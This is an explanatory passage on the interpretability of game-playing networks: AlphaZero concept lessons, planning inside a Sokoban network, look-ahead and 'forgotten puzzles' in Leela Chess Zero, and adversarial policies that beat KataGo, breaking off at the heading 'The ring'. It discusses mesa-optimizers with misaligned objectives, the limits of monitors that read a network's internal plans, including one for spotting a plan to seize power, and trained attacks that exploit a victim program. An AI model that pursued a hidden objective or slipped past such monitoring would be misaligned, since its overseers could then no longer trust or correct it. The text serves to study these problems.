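In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move left Black's king slightly exposed, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster's score on puzzles for this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

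Chess players have long known about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, so any novelty lies in how AlphaZero combines them. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for this concept share. They tried to interpret the concept by linking its vector to those of human concepts, and found connections with gaining space and recapturing pieces, but these fall far short of an explanation a player could write down.

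Together the grandmasters improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make the result very unlikely to be chance. But that error is too small, because with eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.32. The gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors. A cruder check gives a similar result. If each changed score were as likely to fall as to rise, at least eight of the ten would rise about 5% of the time.

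So the improvement is probably real, but its cause is unclear. The new puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two stages at random. Seeing a dozen strange solutions might also have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that players at this level already search for moves that aren't obvious. When they taught the student network, they could compare lessons on a concept with lessons from random AlphaZero positions. No grandmasters received the random lessons. A group that did would have helped show whether the players had learned particular concepts or just a habit of looking for surprising moves.

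## How a Sokoban network plans without being given a planner

AlphaZero looks ahead because its developers gave it the rules of chess and wrote a tree search to go with its network. A network can also learn to plan without being given a search algorithm, and the best-studied example plays Sokoban. Researchers have read this network's plans, changed them, and traced much of the mechanism that builds them.

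### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there. If that corner isn't a target, the level may be lost.

Some mistakes are harder to foresee. Suppose a narrow corridor has a target at its entrance, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the nearest box onto the entrance target looks like progress, but it can permanently shut the player out of the corridor. To avoid this, the player has to work out where the boxes should go before pushing the first one.

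In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban with four boxes. A recurrent network carries a memory from one move to the next. In this network, the memory consists of grids called channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. The network has three layers of 32 channels each, and it updates all three layers three times before each move.

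The training was model-free, so the network had no built-in simulator of the game and no search procedure. It received an image of the board and a reward of 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for finishing the level, and −0.01 for every step. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty.

Guez and colleagues argued from the network's behaviour that it had learned to plan. Its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes. It also solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when the researchers blocked its moves for up to ten steps at the start, so that its memory kept updating while the board stayed the same. A simpler recurrent network gained nothing from the extra steps. A later replication, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), measured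 a gain of 4.7% from six of these "thinking steps", with a slight decline beyond 16.

A network that only matched boards to stored responses would have little use for extra time. But the Sokoban network may have used the extra time for something other than planning, and the only way to find out was to examine its internal computation.

### Reading and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it meets three conditions:

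1. It forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions.
2. It evaluates the plans by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

To test the first condition, they trained their own copy of the network and fitted probes to its memory. For each square, one probe predicted which way the player would next push a box off that square, if ever. Another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square. Each probe received as input only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square.

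In the second layer, the box probe identified 93% of leftward pushes, and 92% of its leftward-push predictions were right. A probe fitted to the board itself identified only 31%, even when its input also included the eight neighbouring squares. Probes for the player's action a fixed number of steps ahead did much worse. The network therefore seems to store its plan as a map with arrows on the squares, rather than as a list of moves.

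Bush and colleagues then drew the arrows at successive stages of the computation, using handmade levels. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, until they met. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the player, then changed to a longer route that worked. In another, two boxes were routed to the same target until one route switched to a different one. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the network found a way round it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it changed its plan in only some levels.

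These drawings are the main evidence for the second condition. They are weaker evidence than the probe results because the researchers picked the examples, and because a revised plan doesn't show how the network evaluated the first one.

A more systematic test used the corridor trap described above, with 80 levels for each corridor length. To solve at least half of the levels, the network needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one when it was 6, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. We would expect this if a route has to grow back from the far end of the corridor before it can affect the first push.

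To test the third condition, the researchers changed the network's plan and observed the player's behavior. They built 200 levels in which the player could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which one box had a short and a long route to its target. Without edits, the network took the short route. The researchers then edited its memory, adding the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route.

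The player took the long path in 90–99% of trials, depending on the layer edited, and pushed the box the long way in 56–81%. Random patterns of similar size had the same effect in about 30% of trials for the player's path and 4–32% for the box, so the arrows do affect behaviour.

Taufeeque and colleagues tried a similar test in 2024 on hard levels from a standard collection. Their box probe predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing a box's planned direction redirected the box as intended in 49% of cases on average. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted an edit as successful if any of the three other directions worked without getting the box stuck. Edits seemed less likely to work when they would have trapped a box.

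### Walking in circles to gain time

At the start of a level, the player sometimes walks in a small loop without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 such loops in a set of medium-difficulty levels. Each step in their version of the game lowers the score by 0.1 points, so the loops look like a flaw that training failed to remove.

The researchers concluded that most loops give the network time to plan. The plan read by the probe was worse at the start of a loop than at comparable moments elsewhere, and it improved 60% faster during loops. Forcing the network to think for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers made the player stand still instead of walking a loop, it then followed the same path as it had after the loop for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

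Training would favour this because a loop of four steps loses 0.4 points, while finishing the level gains 10. Ignoring the smaller rewards, a loop raises the expected score if it increases the chance of finishing by more than four percentage points. When Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the network with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty, it did so in place of many of its loops. Some loops remained, so some are probably accidents.

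### How the network builds a plan

The probes showed that the network has a plan, but not how it computes one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025) inspected all 96 of the network's channels by hand and found that 59 of them, which they call path channels, store planned movements directly. In a "push right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means a box on that square will go right.

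The drawing below is a simplified, invented example. B is a box, T is a target, # is a wall, and a dot is empty floor. Walls surround the whole area. An arrow marks a square where the "right" or "down" channel is high, and + marks a square where both are.

```
      Level          1. Start        2. Extend       3. Settle
   1 2 3 4 5 6     1 2 3 4 5 6     1 2 3 4 5 6     1 2 3 4 5 6
A  . . . . . .     . . . . . .     . . . . . .     . . . . . .
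B  . B . . # .     . + . . # .     . + > > # .     . v . . # .
C  . . # # . .     . . # # v .     . v # # v .     . v # # . .
D  . . . . T .     . . . > T .     . > > > T .     . > > > T .
```

The first stage of the network detects boxes and targets in the image and raises the activations of the path channels next to them. The box at B2 could go right or down. A box could enter the target from D4, moving right, or from C5, moving down.

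**Extend.** Each layer recomputes a square's numbers from that square and its eight neighbours, using a fixed set of weights called a kernel. Some kernels copy a "right" arrow one square to the right and others copy it one square to the left, so a route grows from both ends by about one square per layer. The kernels that turn corners are weaker, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them. In this example, the downward route from the box meets the route growing back from the target at D2.

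Walls and targets stop a route from spreading further by adding negative numbers to the path channels. The route along row B therefore ends at the wall on B5.

**Prune.** The kernels that spread positive numbers along a route also spread negative ones. Suppose that a square's new value is its old value plus half the sum of its left and right neighbours. If B3 is at 0.8, B4 at 0.6 and the wall at −2.4, the new value of B4 is

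$$0.6 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.8 - 2.4) = -0.2$$

B4 now lowers B3 instead of supporting it, and the dead-end route begins to shrink back towards the box. The same happens to the arrow at C5, whose route also runs into the wall.

**Compete.** Path channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square. At B2, "right" has lost its support, so "down" suppresses it. If B5 were empty, both routes would take five pushes, and the slightly stronger one would suppress the other. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes, and one route suppressed the other within two steps. When they cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

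Competition would cause trouble when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network avoids this by storing moves roughly 10 to 50 steps away in separate long-term channels, which are exempt from the competition. Once the first box has passed, the network transfers the second box's move to a short-term channel. Other channels compute where the player must stand to make the pushes and select the next step.

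### Testing the explanation

To check that the path channels hold the plan, the researchers erased the values that a group of channels carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute those channels from the current board. This cut the solve rate by 57.6% when done to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when done to the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

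They also edited channels to change the player's next action. The table gives the share of attempts that worked, with the 2024 probes for comparison.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action, copied across the board | 99.7% |
| Channels for the next action, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
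| Player path channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe (2024) | 82.5% |
| Player probe (2024) | 20.7% |

The highest scores are nearly perfect, as expected, because those channels hold the decision after planning is over. The player's path channels score lower because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves when it was. This may also explain why Bush and colleagues could redirect the player so reliably, since their levels gave it a long walk before the first push.

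The researchers also tested pruning. In 512 levels, they looked for moments when part of a route faded next to a negative number, and made that number positive. This change kept the route from fading in 85% of cases in the long-term channels and 49% in the short-term ones. In one level, the altered network planned a route through a wall.

The explanation also helped Taufeeque and colleagues fix a failure. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and on much larger ones the numbers in its path channels faded before it completed a route. When they multiplied the weights that update its memory by a constant, it solved a 40-by-40 level that it had failed before. The main text of their paper gives the constant as 1.4, but they report in the appendix that 1.2 solved the level while 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop, so 1.2 is probably the right figure.

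Four other networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar channels and kernels. But in the original network, twenty-one channels have no clear meaning, and the researchers can't say how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the player by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The detailed account covers only one game and one type of network, whose grid-shaped memory suits a game played on a grid.

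### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities, such as plans, for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the search for a working design was done by a person and the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

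Training is an optimizer too, since it searches for network parameters that earn more reward. If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer and its objective a mesa-objective. AlphaZero's tree search isn't a mesa-optimizer, because people wrote it.

Nobody chooses a mesa-objective directly, and if it differs from the training reward, inner alignment has failed. A mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective could be more dangerous than an agent with a bad habit, because it could search for new ways to reach its goal in situations training never covered.

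Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is what a system appears to pursue from the outside. The CoinRun agent appears to pursue the right-hand end of the level, but if it has only a habit of running right, it has no mesa-objective. Alignment researchers are interested in the Sokoban work because telling these possibilities apart requires looking inside the network.

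Taufeeque and colleagues claimed in 2025 that their network settles whether mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. Much of the evidence supports them. The network represents alternative routes, its kernels encode where a push will move a box, and it drops routes that fail. It learned all of this from reward alone.

The network's objective is harder to find. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) defined search as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the one with the highest value. They looked for a number representing each plan's value and did not find one, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense. The 2025 paper argues that the path channels act as a value function, because positive numbers spread from targets, negative numbers spread from obstacles, and the network takes the strongest route.

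But these numbers don't track the reward closely. Each step reduces the reward, so a short route should have a higher value than a long one. The researchers tested this by starting the network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one. The network normally prefers short routes because they are usually complete sooner, and no stored number represents the points they save.

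The network therefore fits only part of Hubinger and colleagues' definition. It does a kind of search, but its objective isn't stored separately from the search. What counts as a good plan depends on the kernels that start routes at boxes and targets, extend those routes and make them compete. Developers couldn't read the goal from one place in the network or replace it without disrupting the planning.

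Developers could learn something about a network's goal by looking at what its planned routes connect. Bush and colleagues gave their network levels with no player on the board, so it could not move anything. It still planned routes from boxes to targets, which suggests that its planning is for linking the two. A similar check might reveal a wrong goal. If every target in training had been in a corner, a network that had learned to seek corners might plan routes backward from empty corners when the targets were elsewhere. Developers could then notice the mistake before the player pushed a box.

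## Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, and when it is overridden

The Sokoban network stores its plan as directions on the squares of a grid. Leela Chess Zero's network, which plays a much harder game, also stores information about future moves on the squares involved. Leela normally runs a tree search that its developers wrote. To find out what the network itself had learned, researchers switched the search off and had the network choose moves directly.

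### The network

Leela's network is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It keeps a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, as a language model does for each fragment of text. The lists pass through 15 layers, each of which updates them in two steps. First, 24 attention heads carry information between squares. Each head computes 4,096 weights, one for every pairing of squares, which set how much information one square receives from another. Then a feed-forward step updates each square's list separately. After the last layer, the network scores a move using only the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. The network has about 109 million parameters.

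Look-ahead would help this network because its developers trained it to reproduce the results of tree searches. If it can work out what a search would find, its training error falls.

The network is strong even without search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) cites a slightly smaller version that reached ratings above 2,600 on Lichess. Sandmann and colleagues' bot got lower ratings on the same site, but it played only against other programs and picked its first five moves partly at random.

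### A knight sacrifice and the move after next

In Jenner and colleagues' main example, White moves a knight to g6, giving check. Black has to take it with a pawn, which opens the h-file and lets White's rook give checkmate on h4. Without the rook move, White would have lost a knight. The researchers count each side's turn as one move, so the knight move is the first, the pawn capture the second and the rook move the third.

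The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. They discarded any in which a tiny Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to one of the winning side's moves, because simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve those. They also required the full network to give each of the winning side's moves at least 50%, so that they knew which line to look for, and the tiny network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

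For each puzzle, the researchers made a second position that differed by a single pawn or piece, chosen so that the change stopped the full network from choosing the winning move but hardly affected the tiny network. They then ran the full network on the original position and, at one layer, replaced one square's numbers with those from the altered position. If the swap made the winning move less likely, that square held information the network was using.

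In the example, the altered square was h6, and swapping its numbers mattered most in the early layers. In the late layers, the most important square was g6, where the network reads off the knight move. Both results follow from how the network is built. But in the middle layers, the most important square was h4, which no piece reaches until the third move.

To measure such effects across all the puzzles, the researchers used the log odds of the winning move, where $p$ is its probability:

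$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In layer 10, swapping the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares that were neither altered nor the landing square of the first or third move, the most influential had an average effect of 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%.

Information stored at h4 has to reach g6 before it can affect the knight move. One attention head in layer 12 often carries it there. The researchers set to zero the single weight in that head that controls how much the first move's landing square receives from the third's. The network computes about 1.5 million such weights. Removing this one lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect.

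Other heads seem to work out what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, they picked the heads that match the piece making the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of the square where that piece lands. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking at a random square, had little effect.

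The researchers also fitted a probe to predict the third move's landing square from the first move's. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe fitted to a network with random parameters.

The effects behind these averages vary a lot between puzzles. In episode *38.3* of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2024), Jenner says the effects are large where they occur, but some of the selected puzzles show none. The effects are also generally weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. In that group, removing the head's other 4,095 weights did more damage than removing the single one.

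Jenner also could not rewrite Leela's plan the way researchers had rewritten the Sokoban network's. Subtracting the probe's pattern from the activations often spoiled Leela's play, but random changes did similar damage. No edit made Leela choose a specific alternative move.

### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer lines, including about 2,200 puzzles with winning lines of seven moves. The count includes the opponent's replies, so the seventh move is the player's fourth. Probes predicted the fifth move's landing square less accurately than the third's, and the seventh's only poorly, though still better than probes on an untrained network did.

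The strength of the effect depended heavily on the type of position. Swapping the landing square of a later move had:

- a strong effect when the opponent had just captured the piece the player moved;
- a moderate effect when the player's previous move, the reply and the later move all landed on different squares;
- a weak effect when the later move captured the piece that the opponent had just moved.

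This order was the same for moves further along the line. The head in layer 12 that carries information back from the third move also appears to carry it back from the fifth. It matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more in long lines that don't. Cruz thinks the repeated pattern suggests that the network reuses general mechanisms at different depths. But the differences between types of position could also mean that the network has learned many separate patterns, and Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't rule this out.

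The opponent's replies are harder to find. Probes can read them, but swapping their landing squares had little effect when the player's own moves didn't use the same squares. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter. They also suggest that hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the player's first move look worse.

Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which the network gave a probability of about one half. Disrupting the landing square of one first move made the network more likely to choose the other. Disrupting the third move of one line often did the same. The network therefore seems to represent both lines, and what happens later in one affects whether it chooses the other.

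Jenner told Filan about a similar trial, which used a few positions with two ways to begin a checkmate. The network still evaluated the position as winning when the researchers disrupted only one of them, but the evaluation dropped when they disrupted both. They never turned this into a systematic experiment, because suitable positions were hard to find automatically.

### Look-ahead, search or pattern recognition?

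In a post with the same title as the paper, Jenner (2024) distinguishes look-ahead from search. A network looks ahead if it represents particular future moves and uses them to choose the present one. To search, it must also compare different lines. A network could look ahead without searching if it examined one promising line and, when that line failed, fell back on a safe move chosen by a heuristic. Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead, and Cruz's results with two lines are the best evidence for something closer to search.

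One commenter on Jenner's post doubted that Leela looks ahead at all. Leela might instead have learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when Black's king is on h8, g8 is covered, and a rook can reach the h-file. It could also have learned exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the rook's check. This pattern depends on whether the rook can use h4, so disrupting the network's information about h4 would harm its play even if it never worked through the moves in order.

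The commenter argued that the two explanations differ in how well the network would handle new situations. Suppose no training game had contained a bishop blocking this checkmate. A network that works through the moves could still find the block, because it has learned elsewhere how bishops move and how pieces block checks. A network that relies on stored patterns would play the knight move and lose a knight.

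Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary. A network might learn the bishop's block for one square, for every rook check along the h-file, or for every check by any piece, each more general than the last. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle because the same attention heads are active in many different positions.

The commenter later tested the network on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with just one winning move. Leela's first choice was right in slightly more than half of them. It solved longer checkmates more often than shorter ones, though the longer ones should have been harder if it had found them by looking ahead. Its value network also gave White only about a 40% chance of winning in the checkmate problems Leela solved and about 30% in those it didn't, whereas a player who had seen a forced checkmate would be close to certain of winning.

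This is good evidence that Leela often picks the right first move without working out why it wins. It is weaker evidence about the positions Jenner and colleagues studied, because composed problems are unusual and very hard, and the commenter didn't remove those that a much weaker network could guess. Look-ahead may therefore account for only a small part of Leela's strength and still be important in some tactical positions.

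### Forgotten puzzles

Jenner and colleagues experimented only on puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann and colleagues studied what happens inside the network when it fails. They read a move from every layer by cancelling the contributions of all later layers and sending the result straight to the part of the network that outputs moves.

Players that used these early readings got stronger as the readings came from deeper layers, but unevenly. In a tournament among them, with layers numbered from 0 to 14, the player using layer 5 had an Elo rating of 993, the one using layer 11 had 1117, and the one using layer 13 had 1670. The full network had 2268.

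The top-ranked move often changes several times before the final output. In one puzzle, the solution is the earlier example with the colours reversed. Black sacrifices a knight on g3, a pawn takes it, and a rook gives checkmate on h6.

| Reading | Favourite move | Its probability | Probability of the knight sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | Queen captures on e5 | 23% | 0.1% |
| Layer 6 | Knight sacrifice | 27% | 27% |
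| Layer 9 | Queen check that loses the queen | 49% | 19% |
| Layer 12 | Rook to h6 at once | 52% | 28% |
| Layer 13 | Knight sacrifice | 49% | 49% |
| Output | Knight sacrifice | 88% | 88% |

In this case the solution was the network's top move at the output. In other puzzles, it was the top move at some middle layer but not at the output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They selected positions much as Jenner and colleagues had, and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. Forgetting is rarer in a general set of puzzles, where their figures imply that the network forgets about 450 of 10,000.

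Nearly half of the 8,648 forgotten solutions end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two, like the knight sacrifice. The correct line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles. In 68.3%, the network instead plays a quiet move, one that gives no check and captures nothing.

To test whether the network forgets these solutions because its look-ahead fails, the researchers repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The landing square of the third move was again unusually important. Cutting the single weight in layer 12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Look-ahead is therefore present in forgotten puzzles and affects the probability of the right move, though its traces are somewhat weaker.

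A computation inside a network does not always decide the network's output. In thousands of these positions, Leela's look-ahead does not determine the move, so predictions based on it alone would be wrong. Someone who saw only the quiet moves might wrongly conclude that the network could not find the sacrifices.

### A preference for safe play

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still the favourite after the last layer's attention step. The final feed-forward step must have displaced it. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety, so they measured how the moves favoured at each layer would change Stockfish 8's handwritten scores for king safety and threats. If layer $\ell$ gives move $m$ the probability $\pi_\ell(m)$, and the move changes a score by $\Delta c_m$, the expected change is

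$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

In Leela, early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. Suppose a layer gives 70% to a sacrifice that lowers the player's king-safety score by 40 points and 30% to a quiet move that raises it by 20. The expected change in king safety is −22. If the next layer gives the sacrifice 30% and the quiet move 70%, the expected change rises to +2.

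To test whether this shift causes the forgetting, the researchers used ordinary positions to find a direction in the network's activations that makes it favour moves reducing the opponent's threats. They then pushed the activations the opposite way at layer 13, just before the final layer. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the direction or strength of the push. In the general set, the share of solved puzzles rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. Random directions helped much less.

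The same push also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so it does more than uncover answers the network had already found. Because puzzle solutions are often sacrifices, making the network more aggressive should help with puzzles of every kind. The high recovery rate supports the idea that a preference for safety overrides the solutions, but doesn't prove that this preference is the whole cause.

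The preference also helps in most games. Although the final layer drops many sacrifices, the moves read from it are about 600 Elo points stronger than those read from the layer before it.

The training signal could also have been at fault. Leela's policy network learns to match tree searches, so if those searches favoured the quiet moves, the network would have learned to favour them too. Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on each forgotten puzzle, and on average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. The training signal was therefore right, and such positions had probably been too rare to correct the network. The CoinRun agent failed for a similar reason, since running right had always worked in training, but nothing suggests that it had first worked out the correct route to the coin.

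The network's value estimates also contradict its choice. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, they gave the player a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. Leela's normal tree search uses these estimates and solves the forgotten puzzles if it has enough visits. It needs more visits than it would with the policy from the second-to-last layer, because the final layer's policy directs it to quieter moves first. In puzzles the network already solves, the final layer's policy makes the search more efficient.

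The researchers found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks as well, but they tested the causes in only one.

### A missed mate in one

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) followed individual pieces of information through BT4, a later and stronger Leela network. They trained a substitute for each attention step and each feed-forward step. Each substitute imitates the original step but builds its output from a small number of active components, called features, which are easier to interpret than the network's internal values. For example, one feature is active exactly on the squares with the player's own pawns, and others are active mostly on squares that the player's bishops can reach.

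In one position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. A bishop on d3 protects the queen there, and a black knight blocks Black's rook on f7 from taking it. BT4 gave the checkmate a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for taking the knight with a pawn. Lin and colleagues changed the position or the network's features and recorded the new probability of the checkmate.

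| Change | Probability of the checkmate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Stop three features from carrying the bishop's influence to h7 | 23.4% |
| Mark h7 as defended by Black's rook | 9.3% |
| Take White's pawn on g2 off the board | 91.7% |
| Switch off the feature that detects the pawn on g2 | 90.6% |

The changes involving the bishop and rook show that the network uses the facts that make the move checkmate. The pawn on g2 has nothing to do with the checkmate, yet the network nearly always chose the right move once it stopped detecting that pawn.

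Lin and colleagues think the pawn makes the network overvalue defence. The pawn protects White's queen on h3, and when they switched off the pawn's feature, a later feature associated with a protected queen became 37% weaker. But suppressing that later feature directly raised the probability of checkmate by only 3.6 percentage points, so most of the jump from 29% to 91% remains unexplained. The case resembles the forgotten puzzles, in which caution also displaces a winning attack, but it is a single position that the researchers chose for close study.

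BT4's two most likely moves rely mostly on different features. Among the 100 most influential features for each move, the average overlap across many positions corresponds to about 13 shared features. It falls to about three when the network strongly favours one move. BT4 therefore processes candidate moves largely in parallel. A search could work this way, but separate processing doesn't by itself show that the network compares where the moves lead.

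### How useful this is for AI safety

Jenner considers the look-ahead study scientifically interesting but "only mildly useful for AI safety". The usual safety reasons for studying learned search apply to mesa-optimizers, which have an explicit objective that developers might be able to find and replace. The team didn't look for such an objective in Leela, and Jenner thinks it unlikely that Leela has one. A network can search for good chess moves using many chess-specific rules without representing "win the game" anywhere.

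Jenner also doubts that a rough understanding of a network's algorithm would be enough to make the network safer. Overseers could probably find a dangerous part of a network with probes or similar tools, without knowing how the whole algorithm works.

Another reader of the post was more hopeful. If researchers could read the future actions that justify an AI system's present ones, they might discover that it was planning to seize power, even if it had no explicit objective. Jenner accepted that explicit objectives might matter less than the post had suggested, but gave several reasons why the method might not carry over:

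- Chess probably favours look-ahead more than many other tasks do.
- The study covered 2.5% of a set of puzzles, and the mechanisms seem much rarer in random positions.
- Chess has simple, fully known rules, so researchers know what a representation of a future move should look like.
- Stronger chess programs can supply the correct reason for a move. With a general agent, researchers might not have a single example in which they knew for certain why it acted.

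Jenner added that the results could not even establish whether Leela is trying to win or pursuing something that usually goes with winning.

Forgotten puzzles are another problem for this kind of monitoring. In many of them, a monitor reading Leela's middle layers would predict a sacrifice followed by a mating attack, but the network would play a quiet defensive move.

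## Simple strategies that beat superhuman Go programs

Researchers found Leela's forgotten puzzles by running the network on a large collection of positions. An opponent can also steer a game towards positions that a program handles badly. Wang and colleagues trained adversarial policies to do this to KataGo. An adversarial policy is a player trained to beat one particular opponent, the victim, by exploiting its weaknesses, without playing well in general.

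### The rules behind the attacks

Black and White take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. A group with only one liberty left is in atari.

A group that encloses two separate empty points is permanently safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Players call a group dead if nothing can save it from capture. They usually leave dead stones where they are, since capturing them would waste moves.

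A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores its stones plus the empty points that it alone surrounds, and in these games White got 6.5 extra points for moving second. The superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position.

### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues trained the attacker in nearly the same way as KataGo, except that the attacker played every game against a fixed version of KataGo instead of a copy of itself, and learned only from its own moves. They call this victim-play. Since the victim never changes, any weakness the attacker finds will still be there in the next game.

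The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read or copy its parameters. It started from a randomly initialized network with 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40. At first it lost almost every game, but it could still learn from those losses because it also trained on KataGo's extra targets, such as which player would own each point at the end of the game.

The attacker's search uses KataGo's policy network to choose KataGo's replies. Suppose a trap wins unless KataGo finds one particular escape, and KataGo's policy network gives that escape a probability of 10%. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will find the best reply, so it would soon value the trap at −1, a certain loss. The attacker's search values it at

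$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$$

and keeps it. This is only an approximation when KataGo is also searching, since search may find the escape. A more accurate version runs KataGo's whole search at each of its turns, but that multiplies the cost by the number of visits KataGo uses.

An untrained attacker would learn little from losing to a superhuman player, so the researchers used a curriculum. Their stronger attacker, the cyclic one, first played an early, weak version of KataGo without search. Whenever it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later version. Once it could beat the strongest network, the researchers gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits a move, and raised the win rate needed to advance to 75%.

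### Winning by passing

The first attacker played against KataGo running without search. It walled off one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too and won on points.

Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them before counting. These games used rules designed for computers, which score the board almost exactly as it stands. An empty area that touches stones of both colours counts for neither side.

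In an invented example, KataGo is White and has 50 stones on the board. The attacker has 40 stones and 20 empty points in its corner. The remaining 251 points touch both colours. The attacker wins 60 to 56.5. If KataGo had captured the scattered stones before passing, it would have won by more than 200 points.

This attacker won 99.9% of its games. Its training took about 20 days on a single V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move before passing, it predicted on average that it would win by 134 points, but it then lost by 86.

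KataGo failed at the game it was set to play, although one could object that it played sensibly by human conventions and lost on a technicality. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on these rules at least as often as on any others, received them as part of its input, and had its options for human-style play switched off. But a little search made the original attack much weaker. Eight visits a move cut the attacker's win rate to 15%, though an attacker that also simulated KataGo's search still won 88% of its games.

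The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it had useful moves left, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. But the patch created a smaller weakness. In some standoffs, whichever player moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. Another attacker learned to set up these standoffs, and it beat the patched version but not the standard one.

### The ring

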